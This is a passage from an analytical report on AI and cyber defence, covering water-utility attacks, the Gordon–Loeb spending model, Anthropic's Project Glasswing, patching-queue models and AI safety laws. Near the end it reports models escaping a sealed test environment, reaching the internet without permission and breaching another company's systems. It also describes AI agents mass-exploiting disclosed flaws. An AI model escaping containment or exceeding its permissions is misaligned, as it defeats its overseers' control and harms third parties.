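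The harm also depends on the size of the utilities attacked. A hundred towns like Braham have only 170,000 people in total, whereas about 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized systems serve most Americans, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026). Large utilities usually have more staff, but CISA (2026) warned that even those with mature security might have unrecorded cellular modems. Unlike the few hours of trouble in Braham, a long failure in several cities would also strain the supply of technicians and bottled water.

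Still, the attacks show how easily an attacker can reach many sites that share a weakness. Coordination seemed to be the main obstacle to a very large attack on the power grid, but it was a much smaller obstacle here. The FBI and EPA pointed out that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so a method that worked on one could work on the others. This might help explain why so many victims were in Minnesota, although Small Wars Journal suggests that the attackers may have chosen the state for political effect.

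### The Gordon–Loeb model

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model of how much an organisation should spend on computer security. Let v be the chance of a breach without extra spending, S(z) the chance after spending z, and L the loss from a breach. The net benefit of spending is

(v − S(z))L − z.

Each extra dollar usually reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. The organisation should therefore keep spending until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss.

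Suppose that a water utility's chance of a breach is

S(z) = 0.1/(1+αz), where α = 0.000008 per dollar.

With no spending, the chance is 10%. The first $125,000 lowers it to 5%, and the next $125,000 lowers it only to 3.3%. The last dollar saves one dollar when

0.1αL/(1+αz)² = 1.

If a breach would cost the utility $5 million, 0.1αL is 4, so 1+αz must be 2 and the utility should spend $125,000. That spending cuts its expected loss from $500,000 to $250,000.

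Now suppose that a breach would cost the town ten times as much, or $50 million, once we count closed businesses, illness and other losses that the utility doesn't pay for. Then 0.1αL is 40, 1+αz is √40 or about 6.3, and the right amount to spend is about $666,000, which lowers the chance of a breach to 1.6%.

Spending the additional $541,000 would save the town another $1.7 million in expected losses, but only about $171,000 of that would go to the utility. A utility that considers only its own finances is therefore right to refuse. NotPetya's victims similarly passed losses on to their customers. The gap may be smaller if the town owns the utility, because residents can vote out the council if they lose their water, though they may also do so if it raises their bills.

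### The 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the two families of breach functions they studied, optimal spending on protection never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected without it.

The reason is easiest to see if each extra dollar cuts the remaining chance of a breach by the same percentage, so that spending z leaves a breach probability of S(z) = ve^(−αz). The best spending is then ln(k)/α, where k = αvL, as long as k is above 1. As a share of the expected loss, vL, this is ln(k)/k, which peaks at 1/e when k equals e. The share is lower for smaller k because each dollar reduces the risk too little to justify spending more, and lower for larger k because the first dollars remove most of the risk.

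With the water utility's breach function, the limit is only 25% of expected loss, which the utility with a $5 million loss happens to reach. The town's $666,000 is 13% of its expected loss. A $500 million loss would justify spending about $2.4 million, which is 19 times the budget for the $5 million loss, although the loss is 100 times as large. So if the chance of a breach and the effect of spending are known, expected-loss reasoning doesn't lead to unlimited spending, even when the possible damage is huge.

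The 37% limit holds only if the benefit of each additional dollar shrinks smoothly from the first. If a utility could eliminate an expected loss of $500,000 by replacing its old controllers for $400,000, it should do so, even though the cost is 80% of the loss. Replacing only half of them might achieve very little if an intruder could use the rest.

The model also covers only spending that makes a breach less likely. Storage tanks and practice in manual operation instead reduce the loss from a breach. If they halved the town's loss to $25 million, the best spending on prevention would fall to about $434,000. The town would save about $463,000 in total on prevention and expected losses, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount for the tanks and practice.

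### Small operators

In the example, a utility that would lose less than $1.25 million from a breach should spend nothing on defence, because even the first dollar saves it less than a dollar. If the town would lose ten times as much, $12.5 million, the right amount for the town is about $270,000. Small utilities can therefore spend far less than would be worthwhile for the town.

They also have fewer customers to share the cost. Spending $125,000 works out to 13 cents per customer for a utility with a million customers, but $74 per resident in Braham. Kramer and colleagues report that about 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer.

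Money is only part of the problem, since a new password costs almost nothing. Kramer and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of water systems lack even basic protection. Many have nobody whose job is security, and some don't know that a contractor connected their controllers to the internet. A utility that knows about a flaw may still have to wait for the manufacturer to certify a fix and then shut down the plant to install it, and for some old equipment no fix exists.

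*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls organisations like these "trailing-edge". They depend on old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. Some may have judged, reasonably, that attackers wouldn't bother with them. The paper argues that AI undermines this judgement because cheaper attacks make small victims worth attacking, and because attackers can exploit a new flaw sooner. Even the best defenders may then find that they install updates too slowly at their current pace.

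More attackers would raise v, the chance of a breach without security spending in the Gordon–Loeb model. If v doubled to 20%, the utility that would lose $5 million in a breach should raise its spending from $125,000 to about $229,000. Its chance of a breach would still rise from 5% to 7%.

Some operators can avoid much of this expense by staying offline. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had kept internet-connected technology out of his own system because securing it would cost too much. As a result, he can't monitor the system remotely, which could be a serious drawback for a utility with two employees and many miles of pipe.

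### Who should pay?

In 2023, the EPA tried to make states check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. States and industry groups challenged the policy in court, and the agency withdrew it. The EPA can still require some utilities to assess their risks and keep emergency plans, but it lacks clear authority to set broad security standards.

After the July attacks, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar proposed the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would let the EPA require utilities to fix weaknesses it found. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports that Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican who chairs the committee responsible for water, thought utilities needed more resources. She said many utilities didn't know what help to ask for.

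Several programmes already offer free help, and Congress has proposals for more.

| Response | Who pays | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EPA policy of 2023 (withdrawn) | Utilities and their customers | Water systems that states inspect |
| Project Watershed 250 | Companies that donate services, with government support | Texas water utilities, for six months |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, $10 million | Up to 500 water, power and gas utilities |
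| Water Watch Center | Non-profit partnership | Rural water utilities, in 26 states so far |
| Water Cyber Shield Act (proposed) | Federal government, $600 million a year, and utilities | The water sector, with stricter rules for some utilities than others |
| AI Cyber Defense Act (proposed) | Federal government, $100 million | Operators of many kinds of critical infrastructure |

The Texas pilot involves 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). The White House had been developing it for months before the July attacks and may extend it to other states. Six months is enough time for the pilot to find exposed controllers, but somebody will have to keep them secure afterwards.

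The foundation set no time limit on its help. Its $10 million comes to $20,000 for each of 500 utilities (Greig, 2026, *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*). At that rate, helping all of the country's 150,000 or so water and wastewater systems would cost about $3 billion. The Water Watch Center pays security companies to monitor rural utilities for intrusions (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). This suits utilities with no security staff. But Jake Braun, one of the center's organisers, told NPR that such work couldn't depend on philanthropy forever.

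The AI Cyber Defense Act would give operators free access to the most advanced AI models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). AI companies have wider defence programmes of their own. Access alone may do little for a town whose two water operators have no time to learn a new tool. Braun's group is also working on AI agents that would defend water equipment on their own, which might help such a town more.

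Free help works best where a utility would otherwise have spent nothing. If the utility in the example received $125,000 worth of free protection, it would have no financial reason to add to it and might cancel the $125,000 it had planned to spend. A matching grant avoids this. The utility bears a tenth of the total loss, so if the government paid 90% of each dollar spent on security, the utility would choose the full $666,000 of protection, paying about $67,000 itself while the government paid about $599,000. A rule could require the same protection without the grant, but customers would then pay for all of it through their bills.

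The proposed $600 million a year would provide only $4,000 for each of the 150,000 systems. Giving it only to the roughly 5,000 large and medium-sized ones would provide about $120,000 each and protect most of the population, but leave out places like Braham. Larger utilities can spread the cost of a security rule over many customers, so it makes more sense to require them to pay it and save most of the grants and free services for small ones.

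Some of the cheapest protection can cover many utilities at once. The attackers described in the August advisory used public scanning services to find exposed controllers, and a government agency could run the same searches and warn the owners. The agency could also contact the contractors who installed the modems, since one contractor may be able to secure the systems in dozens of towns.

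## Project Glasswing: giving defenders the stronger AI first

A water utility can change its passwords and take its controllers off the internet, but it must rely on the people who maintain the software it buys to find and fix flaws in that software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave some of those maintainers a head start by letting them use Claude Mythos Preview, a new AI model that it withheld from the public.

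Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that proved far better than earlier ones at finding software flaws and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of them). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long. It had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of Mythos Preview, so a general release would have helped attackers and defenders at the same time.

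The eleven outside partners at the launch were all American and included Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

### How long is the head start?

Mythos Preview was ahead of rival models, but its lead was probably short. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) cites a US government test of how well models write working exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57, the best model from another American company 41, and the best Chinese model 21. But Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

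Access has since widened. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to 15 countries* reports that they included power, water and healthcare organisations. After a government-led review began on 12 June, Anthropic redeployed a successor, Mythos 5, to selected American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Confirms Claude Mythos 5 Redeployment for US Critical Infrastructure Organizations*.

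In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to a product that scans customers' own code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1.

### Thousands of flaws, few repairs

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning those rated high or critical. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. The number of serious flaws fell sharply at each stage between discovery and repair:

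| Stage, open-source code, May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People had assessed them | 1,752 |
| They were real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| They were real and serious | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| Anthropic had reported them as serious to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

Some of the flaws not yet patched, beyond the 75 that had been, were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. But Anthropic also acknowledged that people can't patch flaws as fast as AI can find them. An AI model can search thousands of programs at once, while people still have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report, and design and test a patch. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to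 send reports more slowly.

The backlog has grown since May. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings of all severities in Anthropic's public figures for 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes to these figures.

Glasswing achieved more than those 217 fixes. The count covers fixes from Anthropic's scans of open-source code and excludes most of the partners' repairs to their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, so Anthropic's own list probably misses some fixes.

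Still, the pace of review is worrying. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that in six months the company found over 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years, much longer than defenders' likely head start. The list is also dangerous, since anyone who stole it would have thousands of unpatched flaws to choose from.

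By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck attributes the increase to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, some of the backlog is already fixed, but attackers may be finding these flaws too.

Anthropic responded to the delay with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports straight to maintainers who ask for them. No person checks the reports first, so that work falls to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 that VulnCheck could count, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess. We can't infer the error rate elsewhere from one program, but maintainers who get mostly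 false alarms may stop reading the reports.

The original budget favoured discovery over repair. It included $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations, although partners could also use the model to write patches. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security. That is about $900 for each of November's findings, which might pay a skilled programmer for a day or two.

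### Mosk's comparison with firms that had no access

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, tested whether early access made software safer. He compared 13 organisations with early access to 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. He used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in one group's disclosures after the launch from the change in the other's. The method assumes that without Glasswing, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate.

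Relative to the Chinese firms, firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws as before. Their own staff found an average of 32 flaws a month, up from four.

Mosk also tested other explanations. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms weren't just publishing old reports. He found no effect when he set the launch date a year earlier. Adding Russian firms didn't change the result, but the nine in the sample had only ten flaws between them, so this was hardly a separate test.

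A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gave a smaller increase, of about 40%. These firms resemble the Glasswing partners more closely than most of the Chinese firms do. But the comparison covers only April and May, because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June, and the partners' disclosures rose further after that. The evidence that access increased disclosures is fairly convincing, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

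The firms also repaired flaws reported by an outside programme about as quickly as before. This seems to conflict with ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026), which describes Microsoft struggling to keep up. Both can be true, because Mosk could measure only flaws that firms had fixed and disclosed, not those still waiting for a patch.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. The most encouraging result is that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points after the launch, relative to the share for the Chinese firms. The fall came mainly from zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the maker has a fix.

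However, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the partners' flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. That is 1.7% of the flaws if the partners publish 380 a month and 0.9% if they publish 760, so the share can halve even if no attacks are prevented.

Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". Attacks on newly published flaws are so rare that he can rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall. Attacks on Chinese products also take longer to come to light, so the three-month comparison included only eight exploited flaws in those products. Any benefit could also take time to appear, because attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used by September when the project launched.

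The study has three broader limits. Mosk could see only disclosed flaws, not how many remained hidden. Anthropic chose the firms, including some of the world's largest software makers, which might have improved anyway. A patch protects only customers who install it, and the study could not observe how many did.

### What this says about a catastrophe

Even if exploitation clearly fell, we would mainly learn how often ordinary attacks succeed. An attack causing $100 billion in losses is so rare that nobody could tell from a few months of data whether its probability had halved.

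Such an attack would probably use software that many organisations share, as NotPetya did. Anthropic has said a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people, according to Capacity. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* gives the example of Log4j, widely used software in which a flaw put millions of systems at risk overnight in 2021. Counting repaired flaws gives such a flaw the same weight as one in a program that hardly anyone uses.

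Suppose shared software contains ten flaws, each of which could cause a catastrophe, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. They still have a 65% chance of missing at least one. The remaining risk depends on how good attackers are at finding flaws. If attackers have a 2% chance a year of finding any given flaw, the repairs cut the yearly chance that they find a usable one from 18% to 2%. But if they get an AI that finds every remaining flaw, the chance is 65%.

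Glasswing could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, though not eliminate it, if defenders finish the repairs before attackers catch up. We can't tell from Mosk's results whether this has happened.

### Flaws waiting in a queue

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the race between discovery, repair and attack. New flaws appear at a steady average rate. The defender takes a random time to find each one, then queues it for patching. Meanwhile, attackers who find the flaw attract others, so their number can grow exponentially until the patch is ready.

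Suppose the unit of time is a week. In the paper's example, 0.8 new flaws appear each week and the defender can patch one, which leaves a spare capacity of 0.2. A flaw takes four weeks to find on average, a discovery rate of 0.25. A patch takes a week to make, but because of the queue, the average flaw is repaired five weeks (1/0.2) after it is found. The number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15 per week.

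The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the number of attackers grows at a rate κ that is lower than both the discovery rate and the spare patching capacity. If r is the smaller of those two rates, then over a long time t the number of attackers grows roughly as e^(κt), while the chance that a flaw is still unpatched shrinks roughly as e^(−rt). When κ is at least r, the few flaws that stay unpatched for a very long time face so many attackers that the average is infinite.

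The number of exploits has the same heavy tail that worries insurers. The chance of more than x exploits falls roughly as x^(−r/κ), so the tail index α is r/κ. The table applies the paper's formula to several ways AI might change the example.

| What AI speeds up | r | κ | Tail index α | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 34 |
| Discovery by defenders, doubled | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 16 |
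| Patching, by a tenth | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 13 |
| Patching, doubled | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Discovery and patching, both doubled | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Attackers only, doubled | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.4 | Infinite |
| Attackers and defenders, all doubled | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.9 | Infinite |

Doubling discovery halves the average but leaves the tail as heavy as before, because the slowest flaws are those waiting to be patched. Increasing patching capacity by a tenth does more good. Glasswing's open-source work resembles the second row and may be worse, because the scans also sent maintainers years' worth of old flaws at once, whereas the formula assumes that flaws arrive more slowly than people can patch them.

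In the last row, the defender still loses control even though AI doubles the abilities of both sides. The attackers' net growth rate rises from 0.15 to 0.55 because the model doubles the rate at which they attract others but not the rate at which they leave. The discovery rate only doubles, to 0.50, which is too slow to keep up.

The model's rates are invented, so it provides no evidence that real attacks are near such a threshold. The infinite average also depends on letting the number of attackers grow forever, and it stays finite in a second version where attackers gradually lose interest. The lesson is that money spent on the faster part of a defence may do little for the worst cases.

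In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that patching times have a heavy tail, so a few flaws stay open far longer than the rest. In their model, too, speeding up attack and defence equally can increase the number of successful exploits. In simulations based on the same data, a policy that shifts effort over time as the backlog changes reduced the average number of open flaws by more than 90% on the same budget.

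Attackers are getting faster. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which someone used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents took control of their first victim's system in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

### Detection and prevention

Defenders can also use AI to catch intruders. One bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Detection like this reduces losses if attackers don't change their methods, but an adaptive attacker may switch to something worse.

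Suppose an intruder in a bank can either quietly steal $1 million a day for 100 days or immediately shut down the bank's payments. The shutdown earns the intruder $20 million in ransom but costs the bank and its customers $500 million. Without detection, theft earns more, and the loss is $100 million. If the bank starts catching thieves after ten days, theft earns only $10 million, so the intruder chooses the shutdown and the loss rises to $500 million.

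Prevention doesn't have this effect. If the bank fixes enough flaws to halve the chance of a break-in, both options become half as attractive, so the intruder still prefers theft. The expected loss from an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded falls from $100 million to $50 million.

Detection can also work if it is fast enough to stop the destructive attack. If the bank has a 60% chance of blocking the shutdown, the intruder's expected ransom drops to $8 million. The intruder then prefers theft again, and the bank loses $10 million.

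These figures are invented, so they aren't evidence of how often real attackers behave this way. They show why a bank should measure how much fraud a detection system stops and also test whether it can stop an intruder who wants to do damage quickly and doesn't mind being noticed.

### Defences with the same blind spots

If many organisations rely on the same AI model, they may all miss the same attack. Suppose ten banks each use an AI defence that misses 5% of attack methods. A new method will work against an average of 0.5 banks, whether or not they use the same model. But if they all use the same model, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the method works against all ten. If their defences fail independently, the chance that it works against at least five is about 1 in 16,000.

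Variety may be worth having even if it makes each bank less safe. If the banks used ten different defences that each missed 10% of methods, twice as many attacks would succeed on average, but the chance that a method works against at least five banks would be about 1 in 600, far below 1 in 20. A bank that thinks only of itself will choose the best model, just as companies choose popular software, but a regulator concerned about the whole financial system might prefer the banks to use several.

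Real models learn from similar data, so their blind spots are unlikely to be independent. An attacker who uses the same model as the defenders will tend to miss the same flaws, so the greater danger comes from an attacker with a different or better model.

Project Glasswing revealed a blind spot in older tools. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. After the first few tests, running more of the same kind added almost nothing.

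Mosk's study provides some evidence that the new model isn't similarly narrow. Disclosures rose about as much for flaws that require an understanding of what the software should do as for those that an automatic test can confirm. But outside researchers who had specialised in the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and turned to other companies' software. This probably made that other software safer. It also took experienced researchers away from some of the most widely used code, though a larger number of newcomers replaced them.

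### The Cyber Mission

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched the Cyber Mission, a long-term programme to help defenders. The company acknowledged that although Glasswing's partners had found many flaws, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It also announced OSS Scanner and a programme to provide models, engineers and threat research for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers.

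The eleven founding partners include Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Attackers had disrupted Rockwell's controllers at water utilities in July. Anthropic said that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". The company did not say who would pay for the computing, and it is unclear how partners will test fixes without disrupting utilities, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*.

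Working through equipment makers and security companies makes sense because a single company can help hundreds of utilities that have no security staff. But the programme can't make old controllers easier to replace, so many sites will still need to stay offline or practise manual operation.

### Who decides who gets protected?

Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations could use the strongest tool for finding flaws, and therefore whose customers would be safer first. It briefed US officials before the launch. But Fortune (2026) quoted Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, on a growing "governance gap" as AI enters offensive cyber operations faster than governments can write rules for it. Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control imposed by a company instead of a government.

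There is a good case for starting with the largest software makers. Each repair they make protects millions of people, and a small group is easier to watch for misuse than a large one. Anthropic also had to act quickly, and a public process for choosing partners might have used up much of the defenders' head start.

The exclusion of Chinese firms is harder to judge. Attackers use flaws in Chinese routers and cameras to build large networks of infected devices, which they can use to attack victims anywhere, so leaving those flaws in place endangers people outside China too. But Chinese law requires firms to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, so helping them could give a rival state knowledge of unpatched flaws. Giving them the model would also give them a tool for attack. A compromise would be to report only the worst flaws in widely exported devices,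 and only once a fix or workaround is ready.

Small projects can also miss out. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains that the service is for established projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws. This avoids giving volunteers more work than they can handle, but it excludes overwhelmed projects, some of which may maintain code that millions of systems depend on. These projects need paid maintainers more urgently than additional reports.

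Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to run such work. That body could rank software by the damage one flaw could do and pay for repairs in that order, including repairs to projects that will never be any company's paying customers. It would still have to decide which countries to help, and keep the models and the lists of unpatched flaws from being stolen.

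## Laws and safety rules that set limits for a single incident

Anthropic decided on its own to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. Governments have begun to write rules for such decisions, and several focus on the worst single incident rather than the total harm from all incidents. Engineers have long set such limits for chemical plants, and bank supervisors use stress tests for a similar purpose. A rule of this kind helps defenders most if they can work out from it how much to spend and if somebody can check before a disaster whether they comply.

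### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes "arising from a single incident". One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

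- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The law sets a stricter limit on harm to people than on damage to property. At the earlier value of $7 million per life, its limit of 50 lives is equivalent to $350 million, compared with $1 billion for property damage.

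The condition about human oversight may exclude many AI-enabled attacks. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, people approved perhaps four to six decisions in each intrusion. If a similar campaign did $2 billion of damage, the model's developer could argue that the attack fell outside the definition. The condition doesn't apply to weapons, so the law covers a person who uses AI to make a virus more clearly than one who uses it to attack a power grid.

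SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers.

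SB 53's requirements don't limit the risk itself. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company could conclude that its new model had a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophic incident, publish a summary of that finding and release the model, provided its own framework allowed it. The law therefore doesn't set how much companies must spend on safety. The state can check in advance only whether a company has published its framework and is following it. The highest penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

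### What a single-incident rule leaves out

The steady risk described at the start, with 1,000 incidents a year that cost $1 million each, would not count as catastrophic under SB 53. The rare risk, with a 1% chance each year of losing $100 billion, could count, although both risks cost an average of $1 billion a year.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk can affect how a company divides its safety budget. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on one of two measures. The first would cut the yearly chance of an incident that seriously injures 60 people from 2% to 1%, preventing an average of 0.6 injuries a year. The second would prevent five incidents a year that each injure three people, 15 injuries in total, but only the first would reduce catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

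There is still a good reason to treat very large incidents separately. Companies, insurers and courts can learn from small incidents because they happen often, and a company can usually afford to compensate the victims. But the threat of lawsuits gives a company little reason to prevent damage that far exceeds its assets, as with the maker of M.E. Doc. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophes rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Other laws can deal with those problems.

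A bigger weakness is that SB 53 doesn't define "a single incident". If an AI agent stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies through one shared flaw, the thefts would pass the $1 billion limit only if they counted as one incident. It would make sense to count losses with a common cause together, because pooling can't average them out.

The duty to report incidents may also miss some near misses, which are among the few kinds of evidence about a catastrophe available before it happens. Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which two of its models broke out of a sealed test environment, got onto the internet without permission and exploited a security flaw to reach the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or injury. Deception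 by a model can be reportable without any injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report this incident.

### New York and Washington

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion, and it also leaves companies to write their own frameworks. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, companies will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million each. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

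The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was much stronger. It would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Willkie, 2025). TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* defines critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill would have set a true limit, although courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

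An earlier draft of California's bill, which a State Assembly committee analysed, also set the threshold at 100 victims and required independent audits from 2030. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither state's final law requires outside audits. Both states lowered the threshold from 100 victims to 50 but removed the provisions that would have done most to enforce it. The audits probably mattered more for prevention than the threshold, because an auditor can find a missing safeguard before anyone is hurt.

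The federal government may replace both laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The administration also wants Congress to pass a single national law. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, so no federal statute sets a comparable limit for a single AI incident.

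### The European code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each company to define levels of danger that it can measure, mainly by what a model can do. The code gives no number of deaths or dollars. The company must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, add a safety margin for errors, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also consider near misses and send the EU's AI Office a report before release.

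The code comes closer to an expected-loss calculation than the American laws do, because under it a company estimates both a probability and a severity. But the company may express its estimate in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which cannot be multiplied. Two companies could also set very different levels for the same danger. Like the American laws, the code therefore lets each company decide how much to spend, although it gives regulators more to check in advance.

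CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond what companies were already doing. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce these duties, including by recalling a model.

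### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies had frameworks of this kind before the law required them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The financial figure is at least 200 times California's. GovAI's suggested warning level for attacks on the power grid is $10 billion, between the two.

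OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms. But with a high bar, warnings may come late, as in the earlier comparison of $10 billion and $100 billion grid attacks.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The last criterion gives weight to unrecoverable losses, which an ordinary average does not. Requiring a danger to be measurable makes the rule easier to check, but it could exclude a serious danger that has no test yet.

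In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how its practices fit the laws in California and Europe. The company said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. In it, the company also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), provides for regular risk reports and outside review. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, defines its danger levels by what a model can do, such as helping with major cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

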